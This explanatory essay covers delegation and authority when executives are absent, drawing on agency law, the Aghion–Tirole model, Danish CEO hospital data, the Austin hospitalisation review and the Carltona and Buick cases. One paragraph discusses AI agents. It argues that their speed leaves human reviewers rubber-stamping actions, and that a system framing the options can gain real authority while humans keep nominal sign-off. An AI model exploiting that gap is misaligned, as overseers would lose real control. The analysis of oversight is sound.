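# How organizations handle absent or slow executives, and what this means for overseeing fast AI

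## Formal and real authority when an executive is away

Organizations give particular people the right to make particular decisions. An owner decides what happens to her property, a commander decides when to attack, and a minister decides whether to sign a permit. Decisions keep arriving when these people are ill, asleep, traveling or overloaded with reading. Law, military doctrine, company rules and habit all provide ways to handle a decision when the person entitled to make it is unavailable. People who give AI systems long tasks now need such arrangements too.

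An English case from 1874 illustrates most of the problem. The Great Northern Railway had agreed to carry a man's horse to a certain station, but nobody came to collect it. The stationmaster sent the horse to a nearby stable, and the railway paid the stable's charges and then claimed the money from the owner, who had never agreed to the stabling. The court made him pay. According to Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency*, a person entrusted with another's property can bind the owner without permission in such an emergency if there is a commercial need to act, reaching the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the person acts in good faith in the owner's interest.

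Here, the executive is the person entitled to decide, whether she is an owner, a chief executive, a commander or a minister, and the subordinate is the human who acts for her. Economists call them "principal" and "agent", but "agent" is more useful here as a word for software. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. On the evening the horse arrived, its owner had formal authority and the stationmaster had real authority.

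Organizations usually handle a decision like this in one of four ways. They can hold it for the executive or for a deputy who has her powers for a stated time. They can settle it in advance with a written rule. NHS Scotland's *PGD Guidance for Pharmacists* (2025) describes one such scheme, running since 2005, that lets pharmacists supply up to one prescribing cycle of a patient's medicine when the prescriber is unavailable. They can tell a subordinate the aim and leave the choice to him. Or they can let him act and hold him accountable afterwards, which is roughly what happened to the stationmaster, though nobody had planned it.

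### Four kinds of unavailability

"Away" covers several conditions, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

An incapacitated executive cannot decide at all, for example because she is unconscious or has lost the mental ability to choose. Faster communication would not help, so someone else must hold the power, and the difficulty is how that person should use it. In a UK Supreme Court judgment on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, Lady Hale wrote that the substitute "stands in the shoes" of the person who cannot decide. The Act requires the substitute to act in that person's best interests.

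Sometimes an executive is able and willing to decide, but communication is so slow that her answer would come too late. Whether she counts as unavailable therefore depends on how long the matter can wait as well as on where she is. LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* (2021), a student essay, summarises two English cases that show these factors separately. In the first, from 1921, bad weather and then a strike delayed a cargo of tomatoes, and the railway sold them when some began to rot. It had to pay damages because it could have asked the owner for instructions when the ship reached port but did not. In the second, from 1924, a London dealer was storing furs for a Romanian buyer whom the German occupation had made impossible to reach. The dealer sold the furs and also lost the case, because furs do not rot, these were rising in value, and the buyer was content to wait.

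An executive who is reachable may still be overloaded. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) describes a superior who oversees so many activities that she has little time to learn about any of them, and so approves many projects she would have rejected had she understood them. Better communication can make the overload worse because more questions reach her.

An executive can be present and sign a decision without having examined it. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who take no interest until they receive the finished thesis, when they can usually do little except accept it. This kind of absence is the easiest to miss from outside because the file contains the executive's signed approval.

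Overload often leads to inattention, but the distinction is still useful when choosing a remedy. A deputy solves incapacity but may not help if he is as busy as the person he replaces.

### What an absent executive loses

Aghion and Tirole built a small mathematical model of how one person can have the right to make a decision while another controls it. An executive and a subordinate can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing, which is worth zero to both.

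The executive and the subordinate then each investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The executive succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. Either can raise the chance by working harder, though each further increase takes more effort than the last. The executive's favourite project brings her a gain of *B*. The subordinate may prefer a different project, because it advances his career or is less trouble to carry out, and his favourite brings her on average only a share α of that gain. A high α means their interests mostly agree.

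She has formal authority throughout, so there are three possible outcomes:

- She knows what the projects are worth (probability *E*). She takes her favourite, whatever he recommends, and gains *B*.
- She does not know and he does (probability (1−*E*)·*e*). He recommends his favourite. She approves it, because α*B* is better than nothing and any other choice of hers would be a guess.
- Neither knows. Nothing happens.

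Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

*E*·*B* + (1−*E*)·*e*·α·*B*.

In the middle case, the executive rubber-stamps, or approves without examination, which is rational in the model. Real authority passes to the subordinate, while the executive keeps formal authority. With *B* = 100 and α = 0.7, we can compare an attentive executive with one who is mostly away.

| *E* | *e* | Executive decides | Subordinate decides | Nothing happens | Her expected gain |
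|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 94.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 20% | 48% | 32% | 53.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 64.8 |

The organization chart is the same in the first two rows, but the subordinate's share of decisions rises from 6% to 48% and the executive's gain falls by 40.6. Much of that loss comes from projects that never start because neither of them knows enough, rather than from the subordinate getting his way.

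The third row adds the model's second result, that people respond to each other's effort. The subordinate's return on finding things out is (1−*E*)·*b*, where *b* is his own benefit from his favourite project, because he benefits from his work only when the executive is not there to overrule it. He therefore tries harder when she is busier. If *e* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, her gain climbs back to 64.8.

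That recovers 11.2 of the 40.6 she lost. Even a subordinate who always knew the answer would bring her only to 76, since he would still choose his own favourites. On these numbers, extra initiative makes up for only part of what she loses in a long absence. But a small absence can leave her better off. If she has chosen her effort sensibly, she stops investigating when the gain from doing a little more would roughly equal the effort required. Doing slightly less therefore loses her almost nothing, while the subordinate's response is a clear gain. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-designed firm in their model always gives its managers somewhat too many people to supervise. In a footnote they add that an executive would do better still by promising to play golf, but nobody would believe her promise to stay on the course when there was something worth checking.

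The executive also responds to the subordinate. Her return on investigating is (1−α*e*)·*B*, so with α at 0.7, it falls from 58 to 37 as *e* rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A more capable subordinate therefore gives her less reason to investigate, even if neither of them is lazy.

In the model, the right to decide matters to an executive only when she and her subordinate both know the facts and disagree, because only then would she overrule him. If she gave the right away and nothing else changed, she would lose *E*·*e*·(1−α)·*B*, which is 16.2 for the attentive executive and 3.6 for the absent one. The absent executive would still be better off giving it away if owning the decision led the subordinate to raise *e* from 0.6 to just 0.68. No increase in his effort would make up for the attentive executive's loss.

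### How far people behave like the model

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned this into a laboratory game with 504 participants, most of them students in Zurich. Each pair saw 36 cards on a screen. One card was face up and paid both players a little. Of the other 35, one was best for the executive, one was best for the subordinate, and 33 paid nothing. Both players could buy a chance of seeing all the cards, and the player without the right to choose could then recommend one.

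Executives rubber-stamped recommendations almost exactly as predicted. Those who had seen the cards always took their own favourite, and those who had not followed the recommendation 94.1% of the time. Players' effort did not match the theory as well. Across the versions of the game, between 30% and 50% of the players without authority made no effort, although a small effort cost next to nothing and was nearly always worth making. Effort and delegation did shift in the predicted directions when the payoffs changed, which supports the model's account of incentives. But an executive who counts on her absence to encourage initiative may well have a subordinate who makes no effort. The game also differs from an ordinary absence, because players chose their effort without knowing how hard the other was looking, whereas a subordinate usually knows when his boss is away.

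Fehr and colleagues also found that people keep the right to decide even when it costs them money. In the two versions of the experiment where delegating should have earned executives more, they delegated in 35.5% and 42.7% of rounds, and those who did earned 30% and 45% more than those who kept control. Part of the reason seems to be that they disliked being overruled. Executives who had delegated, found out the answer and then seen the other player ignore it were less likely to delegate again. More executives delegated when the experiment prevented them from learning anything, so that they could never be overruled in this way.

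### Urgency, and what the model leaves out

The basic model leaves out time. Aghion and Tirole add it by supposing that the executive starts investigating only when a proposal reaches her, and that the project earns money every day until it becomes obsolete. Waiting gives her a chance to catch a poor choice, but it loses days on which even a poor choice would have earned something. Suppose α is again 0.7 and her investigation would take a day on average, with the same chance of succeeding at every moment. Ignoring interest, she should approve unread any proposal with a useful life of less than about two and a third days (0.7 divided by 0.3). The shorter the life of the decision, the more reasonable it is to sign without reading, so a required signature may not catch mistakes in urgent matters.

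The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that doing nothing does no harm, which is often false, as with a horse on a railway platform. When inaction does harm, an absent executive loses more than the table suggests, and a subordinate has reason to act on less knowledge. The second is that the subordinate's favourite project is always at least acceptable to the executive. Aghion and Tirole point out in a note that an ignorant executive has more power when this assumption fails. If one of the projects would hurt her, and the subordinate can prove what each is worth, she can refuse to sign until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. She still doesn't know which project is best, but her right to decide gives her some protection.

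### Telling whether authority stayed real

A signature, then, is poor evidence that the person who signed controlled anything. Three questions do better, and they apply equally to a deputy, a written rule or a trusted subordinate:

1. Could the executive's view have changed the outcome?
2. Did she learn in time, and accurately, what was done?
3. Could she reverse it, or change the next case?

The first question uses the word "could" because real authority requires the means to intervene, whether or not the executive uses them. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often the executive overrules people, but they warn that subordinates do not propose what they expect her to reject. An executive who never says no may be powerless, or everyone may already be doing what she wants. She may also be leaving small matters alone so that people keep bringing her ideas. Zheng, Pan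 and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, count a human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it upward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) has a similar list and adds competence and time. By that standard, the thesis juror who first opens the thesis when it is finished has very little real authority left.

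The second question is hard to answer because the executive usually learns what happened from the person who did it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may withhold information that would help her investigate. Suppose he gets half of his full benefit when she picks her favourite project, and his own chance of identifying the project that gives him the full benefit is 0.6. He then does better by withholding the information, since he can expect 0.6 of his full benefit if she stays uninformed and only half if she picks her favourite. When their interests are closer, he has reason to tell her.

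Reversing a decision nearly always involves some loss, and the size of that loss determines which mistakes are worth correcting. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate starts without approval and the executive may stop him later, at some loss. She lets small disagreements go and steps in when she would lose more by letting him continue. The second half of the question applies to acts that nobody can undo. The horse's owner could not undo a night's stabling, whatever he thought of it, but if the railway promptly told him where the animal was, he could fetch it the next morning or leave instructions for the next delivery.

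An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. It puts the human it works for in the executive's position, but acts much faster than a human subordinate. At one action every ten seconds, it takes 3,600 actions during a ten-hour absence. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take another ten hours, so a human who was away overnight is overloaded by morning and starts approving actions out of habit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the American restatement of agency law, which already treats a principal's control over a human agent as incomplete in practice. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole to argue that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026),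 the number of agents one expert can oversee without exhaustion and with few errors has yet to be established. The third row of the table may not apply to AI agents, because the subordinate who tries harder when his boss is away does so for his own benefit, and it is doubtful that software has anything equivalent. The executive still gains less from checking a more capable subordinate, whether a person or a program, because that result depends only on her own incentives.

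## Keeping the decision with the executive or a named stand-in

When an executive is away, the most cautious approach is to hold a decision until she can make it or give it to a stand-in, such as a deputy or an acting official. Nobody else gains any right to decide.

One reason to keep a decision with the executive is that some people's judgement is hard to replace, which is why the attentive executive in Aghion and Tirole's model does better to keep her right to decide. An owner who built her firm knows things that nobody wrote down, such as which customer will forgive a late delivery and what she promised the bank. Letting only one person at a time decide also makes responsibility clear. Anyone harmed by the decision knows whom to blame, and two subordinates cannot commit the organization to opposite things at the same time. When a stand-in decides, the organization loses some of the executive's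 judgement but keeps responsibility in one place.

### What firms lose when the chief executive is in hospital

A chief executive's contribution is hard to measure because strong firms tend to attract strong chief executives. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) partly avoids this problem by tracking how a firm's results changed with the time the same chief executive spent in hospital. It matched the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 with national records of their chief executives' hospital stays. The state pays for nearly all hospital care in Denmark, so medical bills do not explain any fall in profits.

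A ten-day hospital stay cut operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. Bennedsen's business school, INSEAD (2020), gave figures by length of stay when it announced the study. Stays of five to seven days lowered profitability by 7% in the year of the illness, and stays of ten days or more lowered operating return on assets (operating profit divided by the value of what the firm owns) by one percentage point. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 5.8%, probably because the stays were grouped by length, but by any of them a week or so in hospital noticeably reduces a year's profit.

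Shorter hospital stays seem to do little harm. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), covered 8,798 firms and found no significant effect for stays under five days. For longer stays, firms fell short of their industry's norm by a simple average of 0.98 percentage points when the chief executive was in hospital for five to nine days, 1.43 points for ten to nineteen days and 1.67 points for twenty or more.

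Time in hospital also understates time away from work. Bennedsen and colleagues report that employees with no hospital stay missed an average of seven days of work a year, while those who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39. If chief executives recover at a similar pace, a firm whose chief executive spends a week in hospital has to manage for about a month with him absent or working less. We can therefore learn little from the study about absences of a few hours, such as when an executive is asleep or on a flight.

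Something other than the illness might explain the fall in profits. A failing firm could make its chief executive ill, so the economists looked only at illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. An executive could put off treatment until business is slow, so they kept only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. He could also rush back to a firm that is doing well, so they replaced the actual length of each hospital stay with a prediction based on how often that diagnosis leads to a long stay nationwide. Profits still fell in all three tests.

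Other senior managers are hard to replace too, though their absence matters less than a chief executive's. The 2012 version found no detectable effect when they were hospitalized, but the published study, which covers more firms and years, found an effect about half as large as that for a chief executive.

The losses were larger for young and highly educated chief executives, in fast-growing businesses, and in industries with highly educated staff. They were also large in family firms and in firms with no board. This last result has two possible explanations, which lead to opposite advice. The head of a family firm may know things that nobody else does, so it makes sense to wait for him. Or decisions may pile up because nobody else is allowed to make them, so the habit of waiting causes the loss.

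We can't use the study to tell these apart, because its data do not record who decided what during the absence. Bennedsen and colleagues looked for unusual hiring and firing of senior managers around the hospital stays and found none, but a firm can hand powers to a deputy without hiring anyone. The half a percentage point is an average across Danish firms, whatever arrangements they had. Firms with a named deputy may have lost less, or just as much.

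Executives do more than make decisions. In *Public Sector Leadership* (2019), an unfinished draft, Bennedsen, Tsoutsoura and Wolfenzon used the same method on an average of 14,759 Danish public workplaces a year, including kindergartens, libraries and sections of hospitals. Staff were absent more often when their leaders were in hospital. A deputy who only signs papers would not fix this. The finding also fits poorly with Aghion and Tirole's prediction that subordinates try harder when the boss is busy, though sick days are a rough measure of effort, and the prediction was about effort spent gathering information.

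### The US defense secretary in hospital

The US Department of Defense (DoD) looks much better prepared than a family firm. By statute, the deputy secretary automatically acts for the secretary whenever he "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" his duties, without a signature or an announcement. Lloyd Austin, secretary from 2021, had also delegated to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, every power the law allowed him to delegate. The department used these arrangements during his cancer treatment in the winter of 2023–24. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions Related to the Secretary of Defense* (2025) reconstructed the events from interviews with 44 witnesses and many messages.

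| Date | Austin's condition | Who exercised his powers | What Hicks knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 22–23, 2023 | Planned surgery under general anaesthesia | Hicks, for 36 hours | Not the reason |
| January 1, 2024 | Ambulance to hospital in severe pain | Austin | Nothing |
| January 2–5 | Intensive care, without secure communications | Hicks, from the afternoon of the 2nd to the evening of the 5th | That she had certain powers, and from the 4th that he was in hospital |
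| January 6 and 8 | Procedures under moderate sedation | Austin | Apparently nothing about the procedures |
| February 11–13 | Intensive care again, with general anaesthesia on the 12th | Hicks, from late afternoon on the 11th | The reason, before the transfer |

Austin's military assistants started the transfer on January 2 because he could no longer use secure communications. His wife told him about it later that day. In their notice, the staff did not mention the hospital or identify Hicks as Acting Secretary. They thought they were handing over only certain operational duties that require constant secure contact, covering air defence, missile defence and nuclear command. The department said secretaries had made such handovers since at least 2006. Legally, however, Hicks had taken over the whole office. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that neither she nor anyone on either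 staff understood this, in December or in January.

No one told Christine Wormuth, the Secretary of the Army, either. If Hicks had fallen ill, the office would have passed to Wormuth, who did not know she was next in line. The White House learned of the hospital stay only on January 4. Austin's chief of staff, Kelly Magsamen, had known since January 2 but was at home with flu, and medical privacy law limited what the doctors could tell his aides. On January 4, a nurse told them that he wanted "zero contact" with anyone except the president.

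Austin took his powers back on the evening of January 5 while still in intensive care. Doctors sedated him for about an hour the next day and for about half an hour on January 8. Before each procedure he signed a form advising him to avoid, for 24 hours, anything that required unimpaired physical and mental ability. He kept his powers both times. The investigators found no evidence that anybody had considered a transfer, and said that someone should have. Austin told them that he had remained able to function throughout and had refused drugs that would affect his work. They found no clear evidence of severe impairment and offered no medical opinion.

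The inspector general, Robert Storch, found "no adverse consequences to DoD operations", though he said that the handling of the hospital stays had raised the risks unnecessarily. General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that an urgent request would have gone to Hicks if Austin had been unable to answer. But the DoD Office of Inspector General knew of no decision in those January days that would have tested this, so the lack of adverse consequences does not show that the arrangement would have worked.

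The main weakness was that Austin himself judged whether he was available. He decided to resume his duties on January 5 without consulting his doctors. On February 11, in pain and about to return to hospital, he called his deputy chief of staff at 1:25 p.m. He later told investigators that he ordered a transfer of his duties during that call, but other testimony and his staff's conduct indicate that he ordered it at about 4:30. A remedy that starts only when the executive declares himself unfit will often start late, because the illness affects the person who has to make the declaration.

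Many of the 20 recommendations deal with this. The department should define "medically incapacitated" and consider whether an ambulance ride or certain drugs should automatically prompt officials to consider a transfer of authority. It should consider requiring a medical assessment and a period of rest before a secretary returns to work. It should also consider requiring the secretary and his potential successors to report their own incapacity, and it should look for a lawful way for doctors to alert the right officials. The department accepted all 20 recommendations. It had already issued a directive in May 2024 under which any notice of a transfer must identify the Acting Secretary and reach everyone in the line of succession.

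It is still unclear how long an executive must be out of contact before it counts as an absence. The ambulance ride on January 1 lasted 38 minutes, and Austin had no secure communications on board. His staff did not think this worth reporting, because they could have stopped the ambulance and put him in contact if necessary. That view may have been reasonable for most of a secretary's work but not for missile defence, where 38 minutes is a long time.

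### Acting officials and the Vacancies Act

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs longer gaps at the top of American agencies, in posts that the president fills with the Senate's consent. When the holder dies, resigns or cannot serve, the "first assistant" to the post takes over by default, or the president may choose another official whom the Senate has confirmed. Acting service has a time limit, except where sickness caused the vacancy. The agency must notify Congress of a vacancy immediately. Because the Act sets no minimum length for a vacancy, a literal reading might require the agency to notify both houses even when an official is under anaesthetic for half an hour. The DoD Office of Inspector General asked the department's lawyers to settle the question.

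The Act also requires a proper stand-in only for "functions and duties", which it defines as work that a statute or regulation reserves for the holder of the post. Congress included any regulation in force during the 180 days before the vacancy, to stop an agency that expected one from rewriting its regulations so that anybody could do the reserved work. All other work can be delegated to subordinates in the ordinary way, and defense secretaries have traditionally delegated all of it.

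This division is sensible because it protects the decisions that Congress wanted a particular officer to make and lets other decisions proceed. But it depends on people knowing which kind of decision they are dealing with, and the defense secretary's staff did not know this in January 2024.

### When an official's decision counts as the minister's

British law lets officials decide for overloaded ministers without being appointed as stand-ins. During the Second World War, officials requisitioned thousands of properties under powers that belonged to ministers. Carltona, a company that lost the use of its factory this way, went to court, and the Court of Appeal ruled against it in 1943. Lord Greene, the senior judge, reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each in person, so their officials normally exercise these powers for them. Legally, the official's decision is the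 minister's own. *In the Matter of an Application by Colin Buick* (Morgan and Stephens, 2018), a Northern Irish judgment, quotes his practical reason: "Public business could not be carried on if that were not the case."

Under this doctrine, formal authority always stays with the minister, who answers to Parliament for whatever the official does and for giving an important matter to somebody too junior. Real authority can pass largely to the official, since the minister may never hear of the decision. Responsibility stays easy to trace, but a minister who answers for thousands of decisions she has not seen controls them mainly through her choice of officials.

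In *R v Adams (Appellant) (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court limited when a junior minister can decide for a senior one. A 1972 order allowed the detention without trial of people whom the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland considered to be involved in terrorism. In July 1973 a junior minister signed a detention order for Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, and the Secretary of State did not consider the case personally. Adams twice tried to escape and was convicted for it in 1975. Decades later the government released a lawyer's opinion from 1974 suggesting that the Secretary of State had to consider each case himself. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed, ruled that Adams's detention had been unlawful, and quashed his convictions.

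Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, relied first on the wording of the 1972 order, which dealt separately with making a detention order and signing it, and described the document as an order "of the Secretary of State" even when somebody else signed it. He also considered the seriousness of the power, since detention without trial could last indefinitely, and noted that there was no evidence that considering each case would have placed an impossible burden on the Secretary of State. In an earlier case, *Doody*, the considerable burden on the minister had been a reason for letting officials decide. Kerr's approach suggests a rough rule for other organizations: a decision should wait for the executive herself when it is grave and such decisions are few enough for her to make properly.

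The ruling has had strong critics. Landmark Chambers, a set of barristers, observed that people in government had perhaps generally assumed that officials could act for a minister unless a statute clearly excluded it, but Kerr doubted that any such presumption exists. Policy Exchange's *Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona* argues that the court misread the 1972 order and cast doubt on a principle that underpins the whole system of government. Parliament responded to the ruling by passing two sections of a 2023 Act. In May 2026 the government was promoting a new bill. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Supreme Court Dillon Judgment Debate* (2026) that the bill would put it beyond doubt that the Carltona principle had applied to those detention orders.

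Letting a junior minister sign detention orders made it easier to detain people without the scrutiny that the court thought Parliament had intended. But according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), nobody had suggested in more than forty years that these orders might be unlawful because of who signed them. If an organization wants one person to make certain decisions herself, her subordinates need to know which ones when the decisions are made.

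### Northern Ireland without ministers

The Carltona doctrine depends on there being a minister. Northern Ireland had none for most of the period between January 2017 and January 2020. The deputy First Minister resigned on January 9, 2017, and because neither of the two top posts can be held without the other, the First Minister lost office as well. The remaining ministers left office on March 2, the day of the election that followed. The parties could not agree on a new government, so senior civil servants kept running the departments.

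This could hardly happen at Westminster. Morgan and Stephens explain that British ministers stay in office after Parliament dissolves, and that any Secretary of State can exercise the powers of another who resigns. Under Northern Ireland's power-sharing settlement between parties from two divided communities, each minister has full authority over his own department, and his colleagues do not share responsibility for it. Allowing a minister from a rival party to stand in would probably have upset the balance that the settlement was meant to protect.

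The test case concerned a large waste plant and incinerator at Hightown Quarry in County Antrim. A group of local councils applied for planning permission in 2014. Officials recommended granting it, but in 2015 the minister, Mark Durkan, disagreed because he feared harm to health and a weaker incentive to recycle. The next minister, Chris Hazzard, had his department take a neutral position at a public hearing, on the understanding that he would make the final decision. The hearing's report, which favoured the plant, came out on March 8, 2017, six days after Hazzard lost his job.

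By the summer, the environment department was warning that delay could raise the project's costs and leave councils short of landfill space. Peter May, the civil servant who headed the infrastructure department, had expert advice in favour of the plant and did not know when a minister might return. He approved it, and the department granted permission on September 13, 2017. Colin Buick, who chaired a local campaign against the plant, challenged the decision in court. He argued that the department could not make this decision without a minister, and that a matter affecting several departments belonged to the ministers collectively (Deb, 2018, *Buick*).

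Buick won in the High Court in May 2018 and again on appeal in July. According to Irish Legal News' *Civil servant did not have power to grant planning permission for incinerator*, the appeal judges called incineration controversial and significant, and held that departments would violate the letter and spirit of the settlement if they took such decisions alone. The role of civil servants was to advise ministers and be accountable to them. *Background and Policy Objectives*, part of the official notes to a later Northern Irish law, adds that the application also affected other departments' interests, so it should have gone to the full committee of ministers, which did not exist at the time.

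May had good reasons for his decision. He had read the evidence, consulted the department responsible for waste, and knew the consequences of delay. But the only minister who had expressed a view on the plant's merits had opposed it. May argued that the hearing's report had overtaken that view, and he may have been right. A minister could have made the same argument and defended it in the Assembly, where members could have pressed him on it, but May had no minister above him to do this.

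While the appeal was under way, the Department for Infrastructure stopped deciding all planning applications of regional significance, though staff kept preparing the files so that decisions could be made quickly later. The British government then proposed a law to let civil servants act. Energy Ireland's *The role of renewable heat in unlocking Ireland's low carbon future* expressed doubt at the time that the law would cover planning, or deal with the rule that significant and controversial matters must go to the committee of ministers. The Northern Ireland (Executive Formation and Exercise of Functions) Act 2018 allowed a senior official to exercise a department's functions without a minister if satisfied that this was in the public interest. The Act gave officials a legal basis for their decisions, but no elected minister was accountable for those decisions until January 2020.

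### Stand-ins without knowledge or legitimacy

These cases support the main objection to relying on a stand-in, which is that the stand-in may lack the knowledge or authority to act. Hicks had the secretary's full powers for more than three days in January without knowing it. May understood the incinerator file thoroughly, but the courts held that he had no power to decide it.

Lack of information is the easier problem to fix. When Austin went back to hospital on February 11, Hicks knew why before the transfer. Some of his aides still misunderstood what they were transferring, and the first notice, sent at 5:03 p.m., had to be corrected by a second at 5:51 that identified her as Acting Secretary. Congress received formal notice the next day. In January, formal notice had taken nine days, and the department reported the December transfer only after the office of the Comptroller General, who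 heads Congress's audit agency, asked about it. A few weeks of work on templates and explanations made a large difference, but this was one department under intense public attention, so the improvement may not last or be easy to copy.

It takes longer to teach a stand-in the job than to tell her she is in charge. Hicks had an advantage because she had exercised most of the secretary's powers since 2021. A deputy who handles such matters every week needs much less briefing than one whose name is only on a list, and the same would be true of an AI reviewer standing in for a human. But a deputy also has her own work. The Danish finding that losing another senior manager costs a firm about half as much as losing its chief suggests that her work may suffer if she covers for him.

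A stand-in's legitimacy depends on how long the absence lasts. For 36 hours, a stand-in can leave almost every disputed matter for the executive's return, and few people will mind who signs the rest. After a year or two, most of what could wait has become urgent, and the stand-in is making decisions that voters, owners or shareholders chose someone else to make. The usual remedy is to limit a stand-in by subject as well as by time, so that she makes only decisions that delay would harm and that the executive could later reverse. This works well when a defense secretary spends a week in hospital. It would not have settled the incinerator dispute, because delay was doing damage and a returning minister could not easily have removed a plant that was already running.

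## Writing the decision down in advance

An executive can avoid relying on a stand-in's judgement by deciding before she leaves. She can write a standing order that tells subordinates what to do, or whom to call, in a specified situation. Or she can set a delegation limit, such as a sum of money, within which a subordinate may decide alone.

Writing a decision down in advance lets an executive make it while she is well and has time to consult people who disagree with her. When the situation arises, her subordinate can act at once without guessing what she would want, and he can show her instruction to anyone who challenges him. One rule can also settle thousands of cases, so this helps an overloaded executive as well as an absent one. Her own view shapes the outcome, which it doesn't when she signs papers she has not read. She still needs some way to learn what people did under the rule.

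### How a schedule of powers works

Large organizations usually collect their delegation limits in a schedule of powers, also called a scheme of delegation. A manufacturer might use one like this, in which the sums are invented:

| Decision | Department manager | Director | Chief executive and finance director, both signing | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something in the budget | Up to £10,000 | Up to £100,000 | Up to £1 million | Above £1 million |
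| Buying something outside the budget | Never | Up to £10,000 | Up to £100,000 | Above £100,000 |
| Selling a factory or changing this schedule | Never | Never | Never | Always |

If the budget includes £60,000 for a replacement machine, the production director can order it the afternoon the old one breaks, whoever is on holiday. The last row of the schedule lists reserved matters, which only the board can decide, whatever the sum. These include changes to the schedule itself, because managers could otherwise raise their own limits.

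Requiring two signatures stops one careless or dishonest person from committing a large sum, but it makes absences more disruptive. If each of two signatories is away one working day in ten, and their absences are unrelated, both are available on only 81% of days. Letting any two of four people sign raises this to 99.6%, but it lets a subordinate choose the two who are least likely to object.

British public hospitals publish their schedules, so outsiders can examine them more easily than most companies' schedules. Stockport NHS Foundation Trust's *Scheme of Reservation & Delegation* (2026) has separate parts for the powers the board keeps, the matters it delegates and financial limits. It also covers decisions that are not mainly about money, such as authorising clinical trials and new drugs.

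A schedule has to allow for the absence of the people it names. Under DCHFT's *Scheme of Reservation and Delegation* (2025), which governs another hospital trust, an absent officer's authority normally moves up to the next level. Only the chief executive and the chief financial officer have deputies who take over their limits, and if the chief executive's deputy is also away, the board decides. SFH's *Scheme of Delegation* (2024), from a third trust, lets a nominated officer use an absent chief executive's powers after taking advice from the chief financial officer. Moving authority upward is cautious, but it adds work for people who are probably already overloaded.

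Under NHS England's *Scheme of Delegation*, the board stays accountable for everything it delegates, so it requires information about how others use its powers.

### Why a limit can beat both freedom and a fixed order

Economists have studied where to set such limits. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis. He analysed the tension between giving a subordinate a wide range of options and restricting him so that he does not pursue his own aims too far.

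Suppose an executive must leave before she knows how much a repair should cost. The right amount in millions of pounds, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her subordinate will learn θ, but he likes better equipment than she does and always wants to spend θ + *b*. Her loss is the square of the difference between what he spends and θ, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

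If she orders him to spend a fixed amount, her best choice is the midpoint, 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she gives him complete freedom, he always overspends by *b* and she loses *b*². With *b* = 0.2, her loss is 0.040, so freedom is better for her than a fixed order.

Now suppose she sets a cap, *c*. The subordinate spends θ + *b* if the cap allows it, which happens when θ is below *c* − *b*, and each of those cases brings a loss of *b*². In all other cases he spends exactly *c*, and the loss is (*c* − θ)². Adding up over all values of θ gives an expected loss of

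*L*(*c*) = *b*²·(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

As the cap rises, this changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)². The loss is lowest where that rate is zero, at

*c* = 1 − *b*.

Substituting this cap back in gives a loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Arrangement | Loss at *b* = 0.1 | Loss at *b* = 0.2 | Loss at *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order to spend 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full freedom | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
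| Cap at 1 − *b* | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.075 |

With *b* = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. When θ is below 0.6, the cap makes no difference, because the subordinate can still overspend by 0.2. When θ is higher, he spends 0.8, which is never more than 0.2 from the right amount. So for the executive, the cap is never worse than giving the subordinate full freedom.

When θ is above 0.8, which happens a fifth of the time, the cap blocks some spending that she would want. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out this drawback of capping a single decision. She accepts it because from a distance she cannot tell whether a repair is expensive or her subordinate wants better equipment. If he could reach her and prove that the repair was expensive, they would both gain from an exception.

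The cap should be tighter when the two disagree more. When *b*, the measure of their disagreement, reaches 0.5, the best cap is also 0.5. The subordinate always spends up to that cap, so his boss might as well order him to spend that amount.

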